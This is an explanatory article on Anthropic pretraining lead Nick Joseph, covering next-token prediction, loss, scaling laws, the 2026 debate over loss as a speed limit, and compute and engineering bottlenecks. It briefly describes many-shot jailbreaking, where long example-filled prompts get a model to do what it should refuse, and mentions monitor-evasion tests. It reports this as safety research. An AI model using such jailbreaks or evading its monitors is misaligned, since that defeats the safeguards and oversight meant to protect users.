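# Nick Joseph on pretraining and scaling at Anthropic

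## What pretraining is and what Joseph does at Anthropic

Nick Joseph is head of pretraining at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. A large language model such as Claude produces text one piece at a time. Pretraining is the first stage of making such a model, in which it learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic credits these training runs with giving Claude its core knowledge and capabilities. Everything done to the model afterwards is called post-training, and it turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

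Joseph has explained this work at length in two public interviews. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast, interviewed him on 30 May 2024. Y Combinator, a startup investor, released a video interview with him, *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future*, on 30 September 2025.

### Predicting the next word

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Lecture slides from Stanford (2024) describe byte-pair encoding, a simple way to build the vocabulary of tokens. It starts with single characters and a marker for the end of a word. It then finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers want. Frequent words end up as one token and rare ones as several. Strictly, then,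 the model predicts the next token rather than the next word, but "next-word prediction" is a harmless simplification that Joseph uses too.

Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start at random values. In 2024, Joseph spoke of models with hundreds of billions of parameters. In each training step, the model makes predictions for a batch of text, and an algorithm works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have made the actual next token more probable. The algorithm makes these adjustments and moves on to the next batch. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. In *Lecture 9* of a Stanford course on language processing, Hashimoto (2025) lists this among the key ideas of pretraining,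 along with the ability to process large and varied datasets.

Loss puts a number on how badly the model predicts. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take the sentence "The dog chased the cat", and suppose that a half-trained model does as follows (the probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token):

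| Text so far | Right next word | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The dog | chased | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The dog chased | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The dog chased the | cat | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The average of the last column, 2.25, is the model's loss on the sentence. For N predicted tokens, L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens). If further training doubles the probability of "cat" to 0.50, that row drops to 0.69 and the average to 2.07. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A probability of 0.001 for the right word adds 6.91 to the sum, while a probability of 1 adds 0. Raising e to the power of the loss gives a figure that is easier to picture, here about 9.5, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between nine or ten equally likely words.

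Researchers care about the loss on text the model has not seen, because a large enough model could memorise its training data. On new text the loss never reaches zero, because the same words can be followed by different ones. For example, "The dog chased the" might be followed by "squirrel" or by another word.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. A common rule of thumb is six floating-point operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to compute, data and the number of parameters.

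### Why the next word and not a missing one

Next-word prediction competed with other pretraining objectives. Hashimoto's lecture covers three designs: decoders, which read from left to right and predict what follows; encoders, which read a whole passage at once; and encoder-decoders, which read one text and write another. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its training hides about 15% of the tokens in a passage, and the model fills them in from the words on both sides. If "chased" is hidden in "The dog chased the cat", BERT can use "cat" as a clue, while a left-to-right model has only "The dog". According to *Chapter 41*, a university course text on BERT and GPT, this objective grew out of the case for reading in both directions that came from ELMo, an earlier system. BERT and OpenAI's first GPT both adopted the method of pretraining a whole network and then fine-tuning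 all of it from another system, ULMFiT.

According to an unsigned summary of a 2025 interview, *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future* (2025), Joseph said that next-word prediction won out over the masked-word objective because it did better in practice and lets a model generate text naturally. A next-word model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again, whereas BERT has to be told where the gaps are and how many there are. The better results still need explaining, since the masked-word objective gives the model more to go on. Summify's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future*, a machine-made digest of the same conversation, provides part of an explanation by mentioning the dense learning signal from next-word prediction. On a passage of 1,000 tokens, a next-word model gets about a thousand corrections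 and BERT about 150.

Some researchers doubt that next-token prediction is enough. Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led pretraining work for Google's PaLM and early Gemini models, discussed its limits for tasks with many steps in TWIML AI's *Rethinking Pre-Training for Agentic AI with Aakanksha Chowdhery* (2025). She thinks the training data, the loss objective and the attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another) all have to change. She objects to what next-token prediction leaves out, which is not a reason to return to predicting masked words. Joseph may hold a similar view. According to Summify, he expects further shifts as large as the arrival of the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

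### After pretraining

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Joseph's team passes the model to what he called fine-tuning teams, who train it to behave as an assistant, usually aiming to make it "helpful, harmless, and honest". Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or another program scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. In constitutional AI, a method Joseph singled out for praise, people write a set of principles and an AI supplies the feedback that trains the model to follow them.

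Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Joseph for 80,000 Hours, introduced him as head of training. Joseph narrowed that to pretraining and said this stage had historically taken a large part of the compute, "maybe 99% in many cases". That estimate is from May 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026. By December 2025, TWIML AI was describing an industry that had largely focused on post-training to improve reasoning. It gave no new percentage for compute, but its description of where the effort went makes 99% look dated.

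### How Joseph came to the job

Joseph started out working on global poverty. He interned at GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most effective charities, and planned to do a PhD in economics. Some people there urged him to worry about superintelligent AI instead. He thought they were crazy, but he kept debating them and felt each time that he had lost. After a few years of these debates, he moved into AI at Vicarious, a lab that aimed to build general AI but had turned towards robotics. He worked on computer vision there and spent years on locating objects so that a robot could pick them up and drop them in a box.

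OpenAI twice turned him down for safety work. Meanwhile, Vicarious let him spend half his time reading safety papers, and he wrote summaries for researcher Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter. OpenAI accepted his third application, and in eight months on its safety team he mostly studied models that write code and how they would progress, on the reasoning that such models are a first step towards AI that improves itself. After robotics, he found it "shockingly easy" to get a model to write code by adding compute and training it on code.

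Then the leaders of the safety team left, most of them to start Anthropic, and he followed. The new company had no code yet. Joseph found that he was best at making training run faster. He later moved into management and took on the pretraining team when it had five people. By May 2024 he was managing over 40.

Joseph went into AI for the sake of safety and ended up making models more capable, a kind of choice that has critics. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, had argued on the same podcast against taking such jobs, because they speed up progress and leave less time to solve the safety problems. Joseph partly agreed. He was sceptical of taking a capabilities job just to build skills for later, since the field is young and growing so fast that the best time to contribute is now. But he did not accept that capabilities work and safety work are separate. He gave the example of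 many-shot jailbreaking, where Anthropic's researchers showed that a very long series of examples in the prompt can get a model to do things it should refuse. They could only test this once models accepted prompts that long. He also guessed that if Anthropic disappeared, its competitors would not slow down.

The jailbreaking example shows that some safety research has to wait for new capabilities, but not that those capabilities should come as fast as possible. Wiblin pressed him on something close to this, asking why Anthropic should train Claude 4 when there was still so much to learn from Claude 2 and Claude 3. Joseph agreed that there was a lot to do on existing models, but said researchers can aim safety work better the closer they get to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of tasks. That seems plausible, though it is in some tension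 with his own remark that time will be shortest in the last year before AGI. Nobody can run an experiment to test the point about competitors.

### Founder or early employee

"Early employee" is a safer description of Joseph than "cofounder". Wiblin calls him one of Anthropic's original cofounders in the recorded introduction to the 2024 interview, but Joseph says he "went to join" the people who had left OpenAI, and he speaks of the founders as others. He calls Tom Brown "one of the founders" and says Brown taught him to spread a training run across many chips by booking an eight-hour meeting and letting him watch. Joseph's own words ought to count for more than a podcast introduction. Quartz (2026) also describes him as an early hire. The Information, in an organisation chart updated in May 2026, counts seven co-founders. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists seven, without Joseph: Dario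 and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. That list is weak evidence by itself, since the site marks it as unverifiable because the extract it checked from Anthropic's company page names no founders.

Joseph still led pretraining in May 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, joined Anthropic. According to Capital Brief's *OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, Karpathy reports to Joseph and is building a team that will use Claude to speed up pretraining research. Roytburg (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’*, describes an earlier example of this kind of work. In March, Karpathy left an AI coding agent to test changes to a small language model's training code for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements,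 which also cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Joseph had gone to OpenAI to study something close to this, a model that writes code working on the training of other models.

Joseph commented on the hire in a post on X that began "Excited to welcome Andrej to the Pretraining team", according to Quartz. His team has presumably grown beyond the 40 people it had in 2024, since The Information puts Anthropic at around 3,000 employees, up from roughly 300 in December 2023.

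### What he can speak about

The 80,000 Hours interview runs for nearly two and a half hours, with about ten minutes on scaling and its bottlenecks and more than eighty on the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's rules for matching precautions to the dangerous capabilities of its models. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with Nick Joseph, from the 80,000 Hours Podcast*, on The Cognitive Revolution, is the same recording. The Y Combinator video is closer to Joseph's daily work. Its host says it will cover the basics of pretraining, then strategy, data, alignment and infrastructure.

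Joseph has to work under the RSP, but he began by saying that it was "not my direct role" and that the colleagues who designed it knew the finer points better. He helped plan Claude 3's training around its safety tests but did not run them. He is therefore a better source on how the policy affects a training run than on why its thresholds were set where they are.

Confidentiality also limits what Joseph can say. The size of the jumps between successive Claude models is confidential, so outsiders cannot check his general claims about scaling against the models he knows best. Even when Anthropic published the interpretability research he praised, which looked inside one of its production models, it gave no details of that model. He declined to say anything final about the next safety level, which the company was still discussing, and he did not know how much the safety tests cost. He was also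 talking about his employer, and he used the interview to recruit for his team.

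## Scaling laws and what they predict about capability

When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked what people get wrong about training AI models, Joseph named their doubts about scaling. Models get better when labs put more compute into them, he said, yet each time a lot of people say "This is the last one." He understood the doubt, because nobody educates a child by the same method, and it sounds odd that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters should need trillions, or that a model that has read much of the internet should read more.

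Joseph's case for scaling is that loss falls predictably as compute grows and lower loss makes a more capable model, so the next scale-up will help as the earlier ones did.

### Loss falls with compute

Several future founders of Anthropic worked out the first step while they were at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and plotted their loss against parameters, data and compute. On logarithmic axes the points fell close to straight lines, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. A straight line on such axes means a power law. For compute, C, it was roughly

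L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant that comes out of the fit. The formula assumes that the developers have enough data and choose a sensible model size for their compute.

Ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89. A model with a loss of 2.25 would get to about 2.01, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 1.79. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The law was attractive because OpenAI could use it to predict roughly what it would get for its money. Joseph said that the trend in small models, up to GPT-2, gave the company the confidence to train GPT-3, which was expensive by the standards of the time.

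The 2020 paper also gave advice on how to spend extra compute, and that part was wrong. It recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. Their formula has separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

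L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. The formula adds 0.05 for its limited size and 0.25 for its limited data, giving a predicted loss of 1.99. Hoffmann's team then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula adds 0.08 for its size and 0.16 for its data, giving a predicted loss of 1.94. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

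Better methods lower the loss as well, without extra hardware. Researchers express such gains as effective compute, the amount of compute that the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. If the exponent is 0.05, doubling the compute cuts loss by about 3.4%, so a new algorithm that cuts loss by 3.4% on the same chips is worth a doubling. A lab that adopts it and also doubles its hardware has four times the effective compute, and its loss falls by about 6.7%. (Anthropic has also used effective compute to decide when a model is due for safety tests.)

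These gains can be large. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model design a 3.7-fold increase. They compared benchmark scores because loss on a single test text would not be a fair measure for models trained on different datasets. Their largest runs used tens of thousands of times less compute than GPT-3, so the exact factors may not hold for large models. But Anthropic's experience also suggests large gains. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, far less than outsiders had assumed.

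### A limit or a mistake

Joseph defended scaling but warned that it is hard to get right. If a team makes a mistake, extra compute will fail to produce a better model. A real limit to scaling would look the same, and he said it is always hard to know which is the cause.

The 2020 paper's bad advice came partly from a mistake of this kind. Developers usually shrink the adjustments to the parameters as a training run goes on, which lowers the loss towards the end. Kaplan and his colleagues used losses from the middle of long runs, before the adjustments had shrunk, as estimates for shorter runs, so the estimates were too high. Hoffmann's team attributed part of the preference for bigger models to this mistake. For about two years, people had taken that preference to reflect a fact about language models.

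OpenAI may have gone through a much more expensive version of this. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI measures it on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and code is easier to predict than prose. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the company has since got below 0.8.

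Most of that drop is recent. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

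In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of compute available. This is a more ordinary explanation than a limit on pretraining, which someone with access to these numbers could easily have concluded had been reached at the end of 2025. gw offers it as the default hypothesis but doesn't insist on it. GPT-4.5 fits this explanation, since it was a larger model from the flat period and had clearly lower loss than neighbouring models.

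The curve could also mislead. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and Mowshowitz mentions, but doubts, the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artefact of measurement. The horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot against training compute, which a test of the power law would require. The current data make a permanent limit at the 2025 level seem very unlikely, but they can't show whether loss followed the predicted line.

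### From lower loss to better models

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli, Joseph and colleagues at Anthropic, complicates Joseph's second step. It argues that loss falls smoothly with scale while individual skills can appear suddenly. Its clearest example is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family, where accuracy made a jump that the loss curve did not show. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

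Part of the suddenness comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer takes four tokens and only counts if all four are right. As a model's accuracy on each token rises steadily from 30% to 60% to 95%, its score goes from under 1% to 13% to 81%. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), where GPT-3's arithmetic improves smoothly once partly correct answers earn partial credit. This explains some of the jump but doesn't help much with forecasting, because people who use a model for arithmetic want the whole answer to be right.

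OpenAI's 2026 data has the same problem. Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. That seems right, judging by the published record. Labs could use scaling laws to predict that loss would fall, but people found out only afterwards what models could do at each level of loss.

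Lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can have lower perplexity than another but be less accurate, if it is confident enough where it is right. Suppose there are four questions with two possible answers each. One model gives every right answer a probability of 0.6, so it gets all four right, with a loss of 0.51. Another gives three right answers 0.99 and the fourth 0.45, so it gets one wrong, but its loss is only 0.21.

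The biggest complication is reinforcement learning, which leaves the pretraining loss untouched. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and set loss against scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

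| Model | Pretraining loss (approx.) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rises by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, while loss barely changes. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3.

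But the table also contains some support for Joseph. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model like o1 and o3, and both may predate OpenAI's use of large-scale reinforcement learning on its main models. Of the two, the model with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. This is only one pair, but it is the most direct comparison of the effects of pretraining. Lower loss seems to make a better model if the later training stays about the same, but later training has changed a great deal in recent years.

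Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much capability rises without a change in loss, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast over time as they did at the frontier of open models, with a margin of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress therefore did not show up in the loss. The result was similar whether the test text was code or web pages. Ivanov is not sure that it applies to the leading closed models.

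### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to stay within each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring what their models do. Kaplan shares the worry behind this proposal, that AI could improve itself without human oversight, but he doubts that loss is the right thing to limit.

A loss of 0.80 at OpenAI would not be equivalent to a loss of 0.80 at Anthropic, because each company tests on its own text, some of which may be easier to predict, and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models assign the same probability to a passage, with a negative logarithm of 20. If one company divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, the first reports a loss of 0.80 and the second 1.00. Outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves, such as when each one bends,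 but not their heights. Even within OpenAI's series, there is some concern that the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o without correcting for it.

There is still a good case for using loss as a measure. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Lorica adds that it has held up while many benchmarks became obsolete. Loss is also a better basis for a limit than compute, because better algorithms let a lab build a stronger model with the same compute, and those gains appear in the loss.

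Kaplan's first objection, as oaoage summarises it, is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A rule that only required models to stay above a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Faisal reports Kaplan's view that a low loss usually means a model is at least fairly strong, but a high loss doesn't mean it is weak, so a high loss gives regulators no reassurance. Developers can also alter the measured loss by changing the mix of training text or the format of the test. And a cap on pretraining would encourage labs to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models, which could be more dangerous.

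The first objection defeats a limit on loss alone, but it is weaker against Pachocki's plan, which combines loss with other measurements. The last objection is harder to answer. Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress if the open-model trend carried over, and labs under a cap would have a strong incentive to speed up the remaining half. Kaplan would instead track a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the labs.

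### The next scale-up and the human level

Joseph's third step relies on a track record, which has improved since he spoke. Kahn (2025) wrote in Fortune in December that Google's progress had surprised people who believed that AI companies had largely used up the gains from pretraining. A few months later, OpenAI's loss began its steepest fall. Still, the failure of past predictions that scaling would stop being useful doesn't prove that it will always be useful. The track record also doesn't account for cost. With an exponent of 0.05, each further 11% cut in loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so a scale-up can work exactly as predicted and still not be worth the money.

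Wiblin objected that a model trained on human writing can improve by copying people only until it is about as good as the best of them, so progress might then slow down. Joseph agreed that more pretraining data won't make a model superhuman at some tasks, but he thought it would make models superhuman in breadth. He thought Claude already was, since people have to specialise and Claude can answer questions about anything.

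He may have conceded slightly too much, because predicting a text can take more skill than writing it did. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky gives the example of a list in which each line has the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes. The person who wrote it only had to multiply, while a model that predicts the primes has to factor the product. So next-word prediction can reward abilities beyond human level. This doesn't show that training gets a model above that level in practice, and no model is going to learn to factor huge numbers this way.

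Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, where a model can find solutions that nobody wrote down. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress sped up on three of four capability measures when reasoning models arrived, with a trend two to three times as steep as for other models. Those three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, a set of machine-learning puzzles with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This fits Joseph's partial agreement rather well. Pretraining supplies the knowledge, and a training signal that doesn't depend on human examples takes the model further, though so far mainly where answers are easy to check.

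Joseph did not know whether progress would slow down or speed up near human level. If an AI matched people at everything, a lab could run millions of copies as researchers, but the problems would get harder too. The accelerations seen so far may have simpler causes than AI speeding up its own development. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The second doubling could just reflect Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later. According to Lorica, however, Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

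In May 2024 Joseph thought human level was still far off. His usual example was coding, where Claude was "pretty good" but a long way from doing the job of a human software engineer. That example soon became dated. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed an invisible line in late 2025 that put many much harder coding problems within reach. By March 2026 Karpathy's coding agent was running training experiments by itself. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) was reporting that the skills most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

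## What limits progress: compute, engineering, people and time

Asked what was holding models back, Joseph first listed data, compute and algorithms, the bottlenecks people usually name. He treated the limit on algorithms as a limit on people, since researchers have to come up with them, and he added time to the list. In May 2024 Anthropic had "quite a significant amount of compute" and plenty of data, he told 80,000 Hours, so "people and time are probably the main bottlenecks".

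In the interview released sixteen months later, he stressed the shortage of chips. *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future*, an unsigned summary based on an error-prone machine transcript, quotes him as saying, "I think people don't realize how chip-limited AI research is". The next sentence is garbled, but he seems to say that the Claude 4 models people were using were "our first shot". Presumably he meant that a lab with chips to spare would train a big model several times and release the best one.

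The two statements are compatible. The first was a hedged remark about Anthropic at that moment, the second was about AI research in general, and circumstances had changed in between. One likely change is the number of customers. Answering a customer takes about a third as much compute per token as training, so once customers have put three times as many tokens through a model as it saw in training, serving them has used as much compute as training it did. According to Summify's digest of the 2025 interview, Joseph's team was by then designing models together with the people who run them for customers, because compute was short.

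### One model on thousands of chips

Even in 2024 Joseph called compute "the main driver", and much of the engineering he describes gets more out of chips Anthropic already has.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameter itself, its next adjustment and some running averages. A model with 300 billion parameters therefore needs 4.8 terabytes, or 60 chips with 80 gigabytes each, before it processes any text. Engineers usually combine several ways of dividing the work among chips.

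With data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups average their adjustments so the copies stay identical. Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. One chip computes the first few layers and passes the result to the next chip. The last chips are idle when a batch starts, and the first ones are idle when it ends. With eight chips and a batch cut into eight pieces, each chip is idle for 7 of every 15 time slots. With 56 pieces, it is idle for 7 of 63. Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside a single layer across chips, which then have to exchange results at every layer.

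All this traffic takes time, and chips in the same server exchange data much faster than chips at opposite ends of a building. Engineers therefore want to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips, which is difficult if they don't know where their rented chips are. According to the unsigned summary, Anthropic's early team reverse-engineered its cloud providers' data-centre layouts. (One way to do this is to time short messages between many pairs of chips, since the fastest pairs are probably close together.) The team also wrote its own framework for distributed training and its own profilers, which record how long each operation takes. The profilers had to cover many machines at once, because a chip that looks slow may only be waiting for another machine.

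Joseph learned much of this from Tom Brown, who had done the same job for GPT-3. They worked in different time zones, so after a session Joseph got as far as he could with the code alone, and they met again the next day. He learned things by watching that people leave out when they give advice, such as when to use a debugger.

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) measures how well all this works. It is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that goes into useful training calculations. If a lab runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the theoretical maximum is 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

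| | At 40% MFU | At 50% MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations in 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Days to reach 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations | 90 | 72 |
| Days to reach 10²⁶ operations | 289 | 231 |

The improvement is worth as much as 2,500 extra chips. Under the scaling law, it lowers the loss by only about 1%, so the gain is easier to see in training time or hardware cost. Real runs are in this range. Meta reported utilization of 38% to 43% in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

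Anthropic has to do this tuning for several kinds of chip. According to Summify's digest of an interview with Brown, it uses chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, which gives it more capacity but makes the performance engineering harder. Joseph was hiring "quite a number" of performance engineers in 2024, and he did not expect them to know much about AI.

### Finding the fault

If a run performs worse than the scaling law predicts, the cause may be the learning method, the code or the hardware, and the loss curve can look the same in all three cases. Engineers can repeat a training step with the same data on other chips. If the results differ by more than rounding explains, they suspect the hardware. They can also compare the distributed code with a simple version that runs on one chip. If neither test finds a fault, the learning method is the most likely cause. These checks get harder with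 scale because some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together.

Hardware fails often at this scale. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Smaller companies may face worse problems. Willison (2024) quotes Yi Tay, a co-founder of the startup Reka, on rented clusters that ranged from passable to "totally unusable clusters that fail every few hours". Crashes are obvious, but a chip that returns slightly wrong numbers, or a bug that makes the model learn a little less from each batch, can go unnoticed for weeks. According to Summify's digest, Joseph warned that such faults can derail months of training.

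OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4.5. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood annotates a conversation in which members of the team looked back on the training run. Early results were far below the prediction, and performance rose sharply once the team had resolved a few issues. One bug, in a standard function for adding up numbers, caused several problems that had seemed unrelated. It occurred so rarely that people could easily have dismissed it.

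Small errors can also add up across many improvements. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms* relays a warning that labs need a disciplined process for combining changes, or they will accumulate bugs with subtle biases. If 20 changes each have a flaw that wastes 1% of the compute, the lab loses 18% in total, even though each flaw is too small to show up in a test. A similar problem can arise in reinforcement learning (RL), where the software that generates the model's attempts may round numbers differently from the software that trains on them. Customers would never notice the difference, but it can bias the training.

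### Engineers and researchers

Joseph said in 2025 that very few people can "own that whole stack", from how a model learns down to how bytes should move between machines. He had earlier made a more general point to 80,000 Hours, saying its career advice put too much weight on research and too little on engineering.

Joseph used "research" to mean choosing a direction, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and "engineering" to mean carrying out the experiments, making the code fast and building tools that others can use. In his example, thinking of a new model design takes an hour, implementing it takes a week and analysing the results takes a few days. He guessed that 60% or 70% of his team were stronger in engineering, and said most of the team's interviews were tailored to engineering because the need for researchers was a little smaller. He had also seen researchers avoid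 promising areas because the tools were bad and every experiment was slow.

The guess covers only his own team, and pretraining is probably among the most engineering-heavy work at the company. Wiblin found the distinction between engineers and researchers a bit artificial. Joseph agreed that people are on a spectrum, but he thought engineering was a separate career and that engineers could come to AI from other fields. Anthropic's hiring fits that view. Its *Shape how AI meets the world* says that about half of the company's technical staff had no earlier machine-learning experience, and that engineers there do a lot of research and researchers do a lot of engineering.

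Joseph's dream was that twice as many people would get twice as much done, but he said "you never actually hit that" because of the communication it takes. Even so, a shortage of people could hold work back more than a shortage of chips. Before the launch of Claude 3 Opus, several problems came up at once and his team had nobody free for one critical research project. He asked Ethan Perez, who led a safety team, for help, and most of that team worked on the project for two weeks, starting at their offsite in the woods.

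### Why time is a separate limit

Researchers test a new idea cheaply first and move on to more expensive versions if it works. Joseph said the process could take a day for a simple idea and months for a complicated one. A lab can test many ideas at once, but researchers can't design some experiments until they understand the results of earlier ones.

His example shows why more chips help only so much. Take five working days to implement an idea and three to analyse the results, and suppose the experiment runs for five. One round then lasts 13 days. Twice the chips might halve the experiment's running time, but the round would still take 10.5 days. Now suppose an AI writes the code in one day. The round drops to nine days, and the chips are busy for more than half of it. In this way, coding agents, which barely existed in May 2024, would turn a shortage of people into a shortage of chips.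 That may be part of the reason Joseph changed his emphasis, though he doesn't seem to have said so.

He also thought that improvements had become much harder to find. Almost nobody worked on language models at first, and the easy discoveries were now gone. But the field had exponentially more people and compute, and he guessed that the two effects roughly cancelled out. If he was right, a lab would need ever more staff and chips to keep progressing at the same pace. He described progress as "pretty bursty", with good months and bad ones.

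### How much text is left

In 2024, data worried Joseph less than any other bottleneck. A year later, according to Summify's digest, he was unsure how large the useful part of the internet is and whether new text appears fast enough to keep up with compute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more definite. He predicted that pretraining as we know it will end because "we have but one internet", and Tramel (2026), a researcher at NVIDIA, opens a talk on synthetic data with that prediction.

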